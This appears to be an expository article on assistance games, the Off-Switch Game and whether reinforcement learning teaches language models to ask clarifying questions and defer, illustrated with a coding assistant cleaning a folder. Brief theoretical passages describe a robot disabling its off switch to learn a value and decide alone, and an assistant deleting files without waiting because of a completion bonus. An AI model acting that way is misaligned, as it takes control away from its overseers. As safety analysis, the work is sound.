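# Whether language models trained by reinforcement learning learn to ask as assistance games predict

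## Assistants, hidden goals and how language models are trained

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI assistant that works toward a person's goal without knowing exactly what the goal is. In everyday use, this problem arises when a request can be read in two ways. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to "clean up the project folder". She may want it to delete only the temporary files, meaning caches and build leftovers that her machine can regenerate in a minute. Or she may want it to delete everything the project no longer uses, including old data files, some of which may have no other copy.

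The assistant can pick a reading and act on it, ask her which she means, or list the files it would delete and wait for her to approve, trim or reject the list. The last option is a form of deferring, because she can still stop or overrule an action that the assistant would otherwise take. A wrong guess may destroy data, a question interrupts her, and checking a list of four hundred files takes longer than answering a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can mask commands leading to data loss. OpenAI addressed part of the problem through training, in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked and the model received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them. For asking, OpenAI used extra prompting in the product, meant to make the model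 clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Fern and colleagues introduced the formal model of assistance games in 2014 as the "hidden-goal MDP", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The person and the assistant share one reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Under certain conditions, the best assistant asks questions when the answers are useful enough to justify asking, and lets the person overrule it.

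That is a theorem about the best assistant. A company that trains a language model gets whichever assistant its data and rewards produce, which may not be the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a mismatch in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm easily learned to build houses when it could see the plans. When the plans were hidden, it learned to build little or nothing, although a different method produced a much more useful assistant for the same game. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to ask as the best assistant would, or teaches them something else that looks similar.

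### Policies, rewards and beliefs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. A reward is a number that scores what happens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The policy might be "heater on below 70°F", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. With a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. The reward can penalize questions, as in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), where it is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for each clarifying question and another for each word.

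An assistant that does not know the goal can still hold a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible goals. Researchers write the goal as θ. Bayes' rule says how the belief should move when the person does something:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of her action if θ were her goal

Suppose the assistant starts with odds of two to one that the programmer wants only the temporary files deleted, rather than the old data as well. She then mentions that her disk is nearly full, a remark she would be three times as likely to make if she wanted both deleted. Multiplying the odds by these likelihoods gives 2 × 1 to 1 × 3, or 2 to 3, so the assistant now assigns 40 percent to temporary files only and 60 percent to both.

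It would be a mistake to act on the 60 percent reading just because it is ahead. Say the outcomes have these rewards:

| Action | She wants only temporary files gone | She wants old data gone too |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files only | 10 | 4 |
| Delete old data as well | −50 | 10 |

Deleting only the temporary files has an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Deleting the old data as well has an expected reward of 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14. If the assistant asked first and got a truthful answer, it would receive 10 either way, so asking adds 3.6 before subtracting the penalty for interrupting her. If that penalty is 1, the assistant should ask. If she is in a meeting and the penalty is 5, it should delete only the temporary files. An assistant can be very uncertain and still do better by not asking, because the value of a question depends on how the assistant's whole belief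 affects its choice of action.

The general framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with several steps in which the agent cannot see the full state and gets only partial information about it from observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot lost in an office building whose corridors look alike. They show that the robot needs to remember only its belief, meaning the probability of each state it might be in. If the belief is computed properly, no further detail of the past would help the robot choose better, but the single most probable location is not enough in general. They also treat asking like any other action. A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most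 do some of both. Stopping to ask for directions, for example, also delays the robot, just as a detour would.

An assistance game becomes a POMDP once the modeller fixes how the person behaves. Her goal is the hidden part of the state, and her words and actions are the observations. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) model conversations this way. They also let the assistant act first and the person correct it afterwards, which the folder example did not include. Acting first can be better than asking when corrections take little effort and the damage is reversible, but not when the action would delete the only copy of a data file.

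*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives the standard results on solving a POMDP exactly. The problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite, which in practice makes it infeasible at any realistic size, and undecidable when the number is infinite. Every working system therefore approximates the best assistant, which serves as a standard for comparison.

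### Training a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a vast amount of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name but went on to text about governors, senators, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, including their question-and-answer format and any clarifying questions they contain.

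Reinforcement learning comes next, usually in two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which reply they would prefer and then scores new replies. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The training stages use very different amounts of data. For Tülu 3, an openly documented model, Lambert reports about a million examples of instruction-following, about a million preference pairs, and only some ten thousand prompts with checkable answers.

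RLHF usually treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. This is awkward for a model learning to ask questions, because the benefit of a question comes only after the person answers it. Training can instead run over whole conversations. In hidden-goal training, the training program draws a goal, hides it from the model, lets a simulated user answer the model's questions, and scores the outcome against the goal.

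The reinforcement learning itself is usually some form of policy gradient. The model produces several replies or whole conversations by sampling from its own probabilities. Each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on average, and calls the difference the advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights in the direction

advantage × gradient of log π(action | conversation so far)

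where π is the policy. Actions followed by above-average reward become more likely, and the others less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and commonly trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without that network. As *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) describes it, GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses each one's deviation from the group's mean reward as its advantage.

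Suppose that in one such step for the folder example, the hidden goal is the larger purge and the model produces four conversations. In two it asks, which subtracts 1 from its reward, and then acts correctly, for a reward of 9. In one it deletes only the temporary files, for 4, and in one it deletes everything unasked, for 10. The mean is 8, so asking has an advantage of +1 and deleting everything unasked has +2. This step therefore strengthens the unasked deletion more than the asking. If the hidden goal is instead "temporary files only" and the model makes the same four choices, deleting everything unasked scores −50 and the mean falls to −5.5. Its advantage is then −44.5, against +14.5 for each conversation in which the model asks. Over both episodes combined, asking comes out ahead of either guess. The original form of GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which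 changes the sizes of the advantages but still leaves asking ahead. Training favors asking only on average over many hidden goals, and any single update may favor a guess instead.

The update formula contains actions and rewards but no term for the model's beliefs. If the model ends up with an internal estimate of what the programmer wants, that is because the estimate helped it earn reward or because pretraining had already supplied it. The algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples, and RLHF normally includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. If the model almost never asks questions after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning therefore has very few questions to reinforce.

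Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is often mentioned alongside reinforcement learning, but it is a different method. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata et al., 2026) explains that DPO fits the model to preference data with a single classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. In basic DPO, the preference pairs are fixed in advance, so the model never learns from the results of its own questions. If a model learns to ask through DPO, that is evidence about what its preference pairs contained, but much weaker evidence about what a model would learn through policy-gradient training.

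### What the assistant can be unsure about

The programmer's assistant may be unsure whether she wants the old data deleted, whether any script still reads a certain data file, or whether it can reorganise the folder without breaking the build. These uncertainties are about her goal, a fact, and its own ability, and they call for different actions. Only she can settle what she wants. The assistant can search the code for the file name itself, so asking her about it would waste her time. Doubt about its own ability is a reason to test on a copy or hand the job back, since nothing she says about her goal would remove that doubt.

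Ordinary POMDPs model uncertainty about hidden facts in the world. Assistance games add uncertainty about the task, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) distinguishes the two frameworks by this difference. Experiments separate the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly. A model that declines to answer hard trivia questions may be good at recognizing gaps in its knowledge but still assume far too readily that it knows what a user meant.

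### Three claims about asking

"The model asks when it is uncertain" can mean at least three things. The first is that the model asks at the right times, when the benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking. The second, called uncertainty tracking, is that it asks more often when its belief is split over something that matters to the action, and less often otherwise. The third and most demanding is that the belief causes the asking, so that changing only the belief would change whether the model asks.

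A model could satisfy the claim about timing without having any belief about what the programmer means. If every training request containing "clean up" is ambiguous, a fixed habit of asking whenever those words appear gives the right result every time in training. Other requests can reveal the habit. The model would ask a pointless question after "clean up the folder, caches only, keep all data" but would not ask after "archive last year's runs", which is just as ambiguous as the training requests. Even if a model's questions vary with its belief, the belief may not cause them, because vague wording may both split the belief between readings and separately trigger a learned question. If the belief does cause the questions, their timing can still be bad, since a model that is 99 percent sure of the wrong reading will delete the data without asking.

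How often a model asks questions is, on its own, weak evidence about whether it asks as assistance games predict. Anthropic built a tool named AskUserQuestion into its coding agent, Claude Code, so asking is one of the actions the model can select. The Decoder reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it. Complex tasks leave more room for doubt about the goal, but they are also longer and contain more cues that might trigger a habit of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort rose. Longer reasoning might have resolved the ambiguity or only led the model to settle on one reading, and a count of questions cannot distinguish the two. The evidence against the agents is that they were worse than an explicit calculation at judging when a question would help.

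Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show how to test whether a model's beliefs cause its behavior, beyond showing that the two vary together. They first recorded how confident four models were in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then offered the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstaining, with an effect roughly ten times that of the alternatives they tested, such as the topic and form of the question. To test for cause, they altered the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

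The direction came from the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so it may also carry some inclination to abstain. A statistical analysis of the pathways suggested, however, that it worked mainly by shifting confidence. The belief was also about facts, and the action was withholding an answer, whereas asking a clarifying question depends on a belief about another person's wishes and some estimate of what her reply would change.

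## What assistance games prove about asking and deferring

Researchers use two formal definitions of an assistance game, which differ in how they model the person being assisted. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) treat the person's behavior as a fixed rule that is part of the assistant's environment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat the person as a second player, who may choose an action partly because of what the assistant will learn from it.

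### From a game to a POMDP

The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues has the following parts:

- a set of world states S, which both sides can see
- a finite set of goals G, one of which is hers
- her actions A and the assistant's actions A′, usually including an action that does nothing
- a transition function T(s, g, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ when her goal is g
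- a reward R(s, g, a), counted from her point of view
- her policy π, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal
- starting probabilities for the states and the goals

Each episode starts with a randomly drawn state and goal. The person and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees everything she does but never the goal, and it tries to maximise the expected total reward. In one of the paper's test cases, the goal is the folder a computer user is trying to reach, and the assistant offers shortcuts. The person's policy "need not be optimal in any sense", but the designer has to know or estimate it.

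Fixing the human's policy π turns the game into a POMDP with a hidden goal that stays the same for the whole episode. For each possible goal, π gives the probabilities of her responses to anything the assistant does. The assistant can use these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about her goal from her actions. Without π, it could watch her open a folder and have no way to tell which goals that made more likely.

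Fern and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the best assistant is as hard as solving POMDPs in general, even when the only hidden state is a goal that never changes and every action has a deterministic effect. Their hard cases are unusual because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until the episode is over. They also study a milder version, in which the assistant offers help that the person accepts if it is useful and otherwise ignores without penalty. In this version, a short-sighted rule does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. The average shortfall per episode is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. For eight equally likely goals, the entropy is three bits, so the rule misses at most three bonuses per episode on average.

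Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) keeps most of these parts but drops π. Both players see the state, choose actions and observe each other's choices. They share the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's. A solution is now a pair of policies. The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on her policy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that her actions both depend on the robot's belief and influence it, so the problem is no longer a plain POMDP.

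Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the assistance game to a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees whatever both players see, but not θ. At every turn the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a table with one action for each possible θ, and the human takes the action listed for her own θ. Since θ is the only thing she knows that the robot does not, the coordinator's problem has just |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible θ. As in an ordinary POMDP, the robot needs to remember only its belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This is the formal basis for expecting a good assistant's questions to depend on its belief.

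The coordinator has many tables to choose from. If the programmer in the folder example has three possible replies and five possible goals, there are 3⁵ = 243 tables, and the coordinator must consider each one with each of the assistant's actions. The construction also assumes that the programmer and the assistant agreed on a joint plan before she learned θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Real assistants therefore need some fixed model of the person, and the theorems then describe the best response to that model, which may not resemble her.

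### When uncertainty changes nothing

Write b(θ) for the assistant's belief. The expected reward of an action a in state s is

R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) × R(s, a; θ), summed over all θ

Suppose nothing the assistant can do or see will change b. Then the same weights apply at every later step, and the expected total reward of any plan equals its total under the averaged reward R̄. The assistant therefore chooses the same plans as it would if it were certain that R̄ was the true reward.

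Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a two-stage game in which a human first gives a demonstration and the robot then works alone. They prove that in the second stage the robot can do no better than act on its mean estimate of what the human values. In their example, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. On seeing two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It is still uncertain about θ, but it will get no more information, so it acts as though θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

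Asking becomes worthwhile when an answer can arrive before the assistant commits itself. The value of a question is then

Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward without asking)

Before subtracting any penalty for asking, this quantity is never negative, because the assistant could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It is above zero only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant does.

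In the same example, the human has a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each item is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. If she considered only her own output, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that assumes she considers only her own output will therefore misinterpret her demonstration when she is trying to teach it.

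### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce deference to a single decision. Their question was when a robot would leave its own off switch working, given that almost any goal is harder to achieve once someone has switched the robot off. The robot is considering one action, worth U to the human. She acts on the true value of U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options, with these payoffs for both players:

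| Robot's choice | She lets it go ahead | She switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing her | U | U |
| Announce the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her.

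In a simpler version of the folder problem, the programmer's assistant has picked out a batch of old files and can only delete them, propose the deletion and wait, or stop. Deleting them is worth +10 to the programmer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and stopping is worth 0. If the assistant waits and she judges correctly, she allows the good deletion and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and Δ is 7 − 1 = 6. A truthful answer to "may I delete these?" also adds 6, so asking is worthwhile as long as the question itself lowers her payoff by less than 6.

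The first theorem of the Off-Switch Game covers every such case with a rational human, meaning one who allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. It proves that Δ is never negative in these cases. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best choice. The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the harm the human blocks, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 20 = 6 here. Compared with stopping, it keeps the benefit she allows, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Δ is the smaller of the two gains, and neither can be negative. The same reasoning shows that free information, which here is the human's decision, can never hurt a decision-maker.

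The result holds only if her decision is related to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who approves the action at random, with a fixed probability p regardless of its worth. Suppose the programmer clicks "approve" on 70 percent of proposals without reading them. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 from acting at once. A programmer who reads every proposal would also approve 70 percent of them in this example, so an assistant cannot tell the two apart by how often they approve, but waiting for the one who reads is worth 7.

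This does not count against Fern and colleagues' fixed π. The person in their model follows a fixed rule, but that rule depends on her goal, so her replies carry information about it. In the chance-event model, the replies do not depend on her goal.

### How much error and confidence deference can bear

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to act without her. If the assistant knows the deletion is worth 10, and the programmer wrongly blocks such deletions one time in twenty, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, as a corollary of their theorem, that waiting is among the best choices for a robot with no uncertainty about U only if the human is rational.

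For an uncertain robot, her mistakes count against the value of her information. Let the programmer err with probability ε in either direction, blocking good deletions and approving bad ones. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε. It beats acting at once as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the assistant should put up with a programmer who is wrong more than four times in ten. That tolerance changes quickly with the assistant's belief:

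| Probability that she wants the deletion | Act at once | Wait for a rational person | Δ | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

At a belief of 0.99, Δ is only 0.2, and an error rate of 2 percent is enough to remove any reason to wait. The assistant therefore has less reason to defer to her as it learns more about what she wants.

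The incentive in this table is largest at two thirds, where deleting and stopping are equally good. It is smaller at one half, where the assistant is most unsure which of the two readings is right. A test that rewards asking most often at one half would therefore penalize optimal behavior, unless the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

A flat error rate is a crude model of a person, since people seldom miss proposals that would do them serious harm. In the paper's model of a noisily rational human, she lets the action through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices, so she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are large. With β at 10, the programmer would approve the good deletion 73 percent of the time and the disastrous one 12 percent of the time, and waiting for her is still worth about 4.4. Acting at once becomes as good as waiting only when β reaches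 about 95, where her choices are close to random.

For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a second theorem splits the incentive into a gain and a loss:

Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope is the rate at which her probability of approving rises as U rises. The second term is the robot's expected loss if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, hit its off switch equally often. Deferring is better when the first term exceeds the second, so the robot must be uncertain about U and the human's choices must respond to what is at stake. If her approval did not rise with U on average, no amount of uncertainty would make waiting better. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's estimate of what it should do is good enough, and the toddler knows very little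 about driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Making an assistant more unsure than it should be strengthens its incentive to wait but, past a point, reduces the value it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this numerically with a robot that gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, and the loss from too much doubt was sharper when it had more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out every source of information except the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, find out U, and then decide for itself. The programmer's assistant could similarly search her notes and then delete the files without asking.

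### Questions that bear on the next action

The Off-Switch Game offers one question at one moment, but a working assistant has to choose among many possible questions, most of which are not worth asking. A question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant still puts the probability that the programmer wants the deletion at 0.7, and it could ask her whether the project is finished. She is equally likely to say yes or no, and deleting beats stopping whenever the probability is above two thirds. If a yes would raise the probability to 0.72 and a no would lower it to 0.68, the assistant would delete after either reply, so the question is worth nothing even though the assistant would learn something about her. If the replies would instead move the probability to 0.8 or 0.6, deleting would be worth 4 after a yes and −2 after a no. The assistant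 would then delete after a yes and stop after a no, for an average of 2. Deleting without asking would average 1, so the question is worth 1.

The same calculation determines when to ask. Suppose half the folders the assistant cleans contain no old data. If it asks about old data before looking, it has to ask every time. If it first deletes the caches, which she wants gone in any case, and asks only when it finds old data, it asks half as often and loses nothing by waiting. The best assistant postpones a question until its next action depends on the answer, unless she may be unavailable by then or asking late would be more burdensome.

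An assistant can behave like this only if the same policy that carries out the task also decides what to learn. Shah and colleagues argued for this design in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which compares assistance with methods that first learn a reward and then optimise it. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) describe the argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, assistance games combine learning the reward and choosing actions in a single policy, so teaching and active learning can emerge without anyone programming them in. A two-stage method has to settle the reward before the task begins. In the second stage it has no one to ask, so it acts on an average, like the robot alone with its paperclips and staples. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism of autocomplete assistants, that they predict or replace the user's actions instead of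 complementing them.

The criticism applies to a reward learned once and then frozen. It is weaker if the designers collect new feedback between rounds of optimisation, though even then the assistant does not choose what to ask during a task. A single policy also has to solve a harder problem, judging by the number of coordinator's tables described earlier.

### When the assistant knows something she does not

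In the original Off-Switch Game, the human knows U and everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that the assistant can then be right not to wait for the human, even if she is perfectly rational.

Their example also involves deleting files, but the uncertainty is about software. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code to delete her files. The code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the assistant can see which. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

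| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to approve or refuse without knowing which version its code is for. Her best rule is to approve when her machine runs version 2.0 and refuse when it runs version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with version 2.0 code. This raises the average to 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best possible. Running version 1.0 code without asking helps because that code does little damage on the wrong machine and has a payoff of 3 on the right one, where she would have refused it.

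If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she would approve only the matches, and waiting would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can safely leave the decision to the human. But giving the human more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, can make the best assistant wait less often, even though neither change lowers the expected payoff. For the programmer's assistant, this is a reason to list the files and mention that a script still reads two of them, rather than just ask "may I clean up?".

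### The premises

These theorems describe the best assistant under five conditions, and each can fail in a real one.

- The assistant and the person share one reward. If the deleting assistant also received a bonus of 25 for finishing the job, a wanted deletion would be worth 35 to it and an unwanted one 5. It would then do better by deleting than by waiting, however sure it was that she would judge correctly.
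- The assistant starts from the right prior, the belief it holds before she has said or done anything. Suppose a question costs 1. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.7 will delete without asking and earn 1 on average, when asking would have earned 6. The opposite mistake, asking at a supposed 0.7 when the truth is 0.99, loses only 0.8. Overconfidence is the costlier error in this example because the unwanted deletion does so much damage.
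- The person is informative. She has to know what she wants, her replies have to depend on it, and the assistant has to read them correctly. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Hadfield-Menell gave the person's knowledge of her own goal as an assumption of the model. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), help from an assistant that ignored the fact that its user was still learning could be worse than no help.
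- The question is cheap. In the Off-Switch Game, waiting costs nothing, and Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results need this. With a cost, the assistant should ask only when Δ is larger than the cost, so at a belief of 0.99 even a question costing 0.3 is too expensive.
- The assistant follows an optimal policy. The proofs concern a policy that maximises expected reward, and a model trained by policy gradient may fall short of it, asking too much, too little or about the wrong thing. For a setting in which the two sides interact over and over, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms.

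## The case that reinforcement learning on hidden goals teaches optimal asking

The theorems assume an optimal policy, which training has to produce. On the most optimistic view, ordinary reinforcement learning can do this. When a model is trained on hidden goals, policy-gradient updates should push it toward asking whenever asking increases expected reward, even though nobody programmed in beliefs about the goal or the value of a question. The central step of this argument is exact, and the doubts are about the assumptions around it.

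### What the updates average over

Let h be the history, meaning every message so far, and let π(a | h) be the probability that the model takes action a after h. The model's input never includes the goal θ, so two conversations with the same history have the same action probabilities even if their goals differ.

Let Q(θ, h, a) be the average total reward when the goal is θ and the model takes action a after h, then carries on with its current policy. Let V(θ, h) be the average of Q over the actions the model might take. The advantage A(θ, h, a) is Q minus V. The policy-gradient update multiplies it by the gradient of log π(a | h), which is the same for every goal. Averaged over all the training conversations that reach h, the contribution of action a is therefore

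[Σ P(θ | h) × A(θ, h, a), summed over all θ] × gradient of log π(a | h)

P(θ | h) is the share of those conversations in which the goal was θ. That share is proportional to the product of how often the program draws θ, how likely the simulated user's messages are under θ, and how likely the model's actions were. The model's actions depend only on the history, so the last factor is the same for every goal and cancels. The first two are the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so P(θ | h) is the posterior, the belief that a correct calculation would give after h.

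Counting conversations in the folder example gives the same result. Suppose the program runs 900 conversations. In 600 of them the programmer wants only the temporary files deleted, and in the other 300 she wants the old data deleted as well. She mentions her full disk in 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, or 60 and 90 conversations. Of these 150 conversations, 40 percent have the first goal and 60 percent the second. These proportions equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave earlier.

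*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) contains a general theorem of this kind, for training in which the network that estimates the baseline receives hidden information and the policy does not. PPO's baseline network can therefore receive the goal during training without changing the expected update, as long as it also receives the conversation. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) explains that a baseline network given only the state could bias the update, because the policy can behave differently after two histories that lead to the same state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves the averaging step for hidden signals that reveal less than the full state, which would cover a partial description of the goal.

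### The folder example under training

Take the 150 conversations with the disk remark, and suppose that at this point in training the model asks 10 percent of the time, deletes only the temporary files 30 percent of the time, and deletes the old data as well 60 percent of the time. With the rewards used earlier and a penalty of 1 for a question, the advantages are:

| Action | She wants only temporary files gone (40%) | She wants old data gone too (60%) | Average |
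|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then act on the answer | +35.1 | +0.9 | +14.6 |
| Delete temporary files only | +36.1 | −4.1 | +12.0 |
| Delete old data as well | −23.9 | +1.9 | −8.4 |

A correct guess earns more reward than asking under either goal alone. Asking earns the most only when reward is averaged over both goals, and the expected update follows that average.

The advantage compares an action with the model's current average behavior, which can be much worse than the best alternative. Early in training, the model in this example deletes the old data so often that even a question with a penalty of 5 would have an advantage of about +11. Training can therefore make the model more likely to ask questions that are not worth asking. This changes as the model stops deleting the old data. Once it deletes only the temporary files 90 percent of the time and asks the other 10 percent, a question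 with a penalty of 1 has an advantage of +2.3, and one with a penalty of 5 has an advantage of −1.3. The question's value is 3.6, so training now favors asking only when the penalty is smaller than that.

The same process can make asking depend on what the programmer has said. She wants only the temporary files deleted in 72 percent of the 750 conversations without the disk remark. Deleting just those files then returns 8.32 on average, and asking first would add only 1.68. If asking reduces the return by 2, the best policy asks after the disk remark and otherwise deletes the temporary files immediately. The derivation also applies to deferring, because training can estimate the average return of listing the files and waiting. Waiting becomes more likely if the simulated user's approvals depend on the goal closely enough for this to increase the return.

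GRPO samples each group of conversations from one prompt. If the conversations in a group also share a goal, subtracting the group's mean reward does no harm, but the common step of dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, which is part of GRPO's original form, breaks the argument. Division gives less weight to goals on which rewards vary widely, and those may be the goals with a disaster among the possible outcomes. In the table, with large groups, it would change the average advantage of deleting the old data without asking from −8.4 to about +0.1. Asking would still have the highest average advantage, but the update would also slightly favor deleting without asking.

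### Networks that learn to act on a belief

The derivation gives the direction of each update. Research on meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, describes where those updates lead if training reaches the optimum. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies networks with a memory. The program draws a hidden task at the start of each episode and keeps the network's weights fixed until the episode ends, so the network must store anything it learns about the task in its memory. Because the network cannot see which task it faces, its training samples look, on average, as if they came from the Bayesian posterior. The paper calls such samples "Bayes-filtered". A network that fits them perfectly behaves as if it were updating a belief about the task.

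In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, each episode is a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far. If every bias is equally likely at first, it puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is two thirds after three heads in four tosses. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses without giving it the formula. They then plotted its memory states, which closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

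Predicting a coin flip involves no choice about what to learn. The corresponding result for decisions is that the trained network acts as a Bayes-optimal agent, which means it maximises expected reward under its current belief, taking into account the future benefit of information. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a method that learns the value of each action, and note that policy gradients also work.

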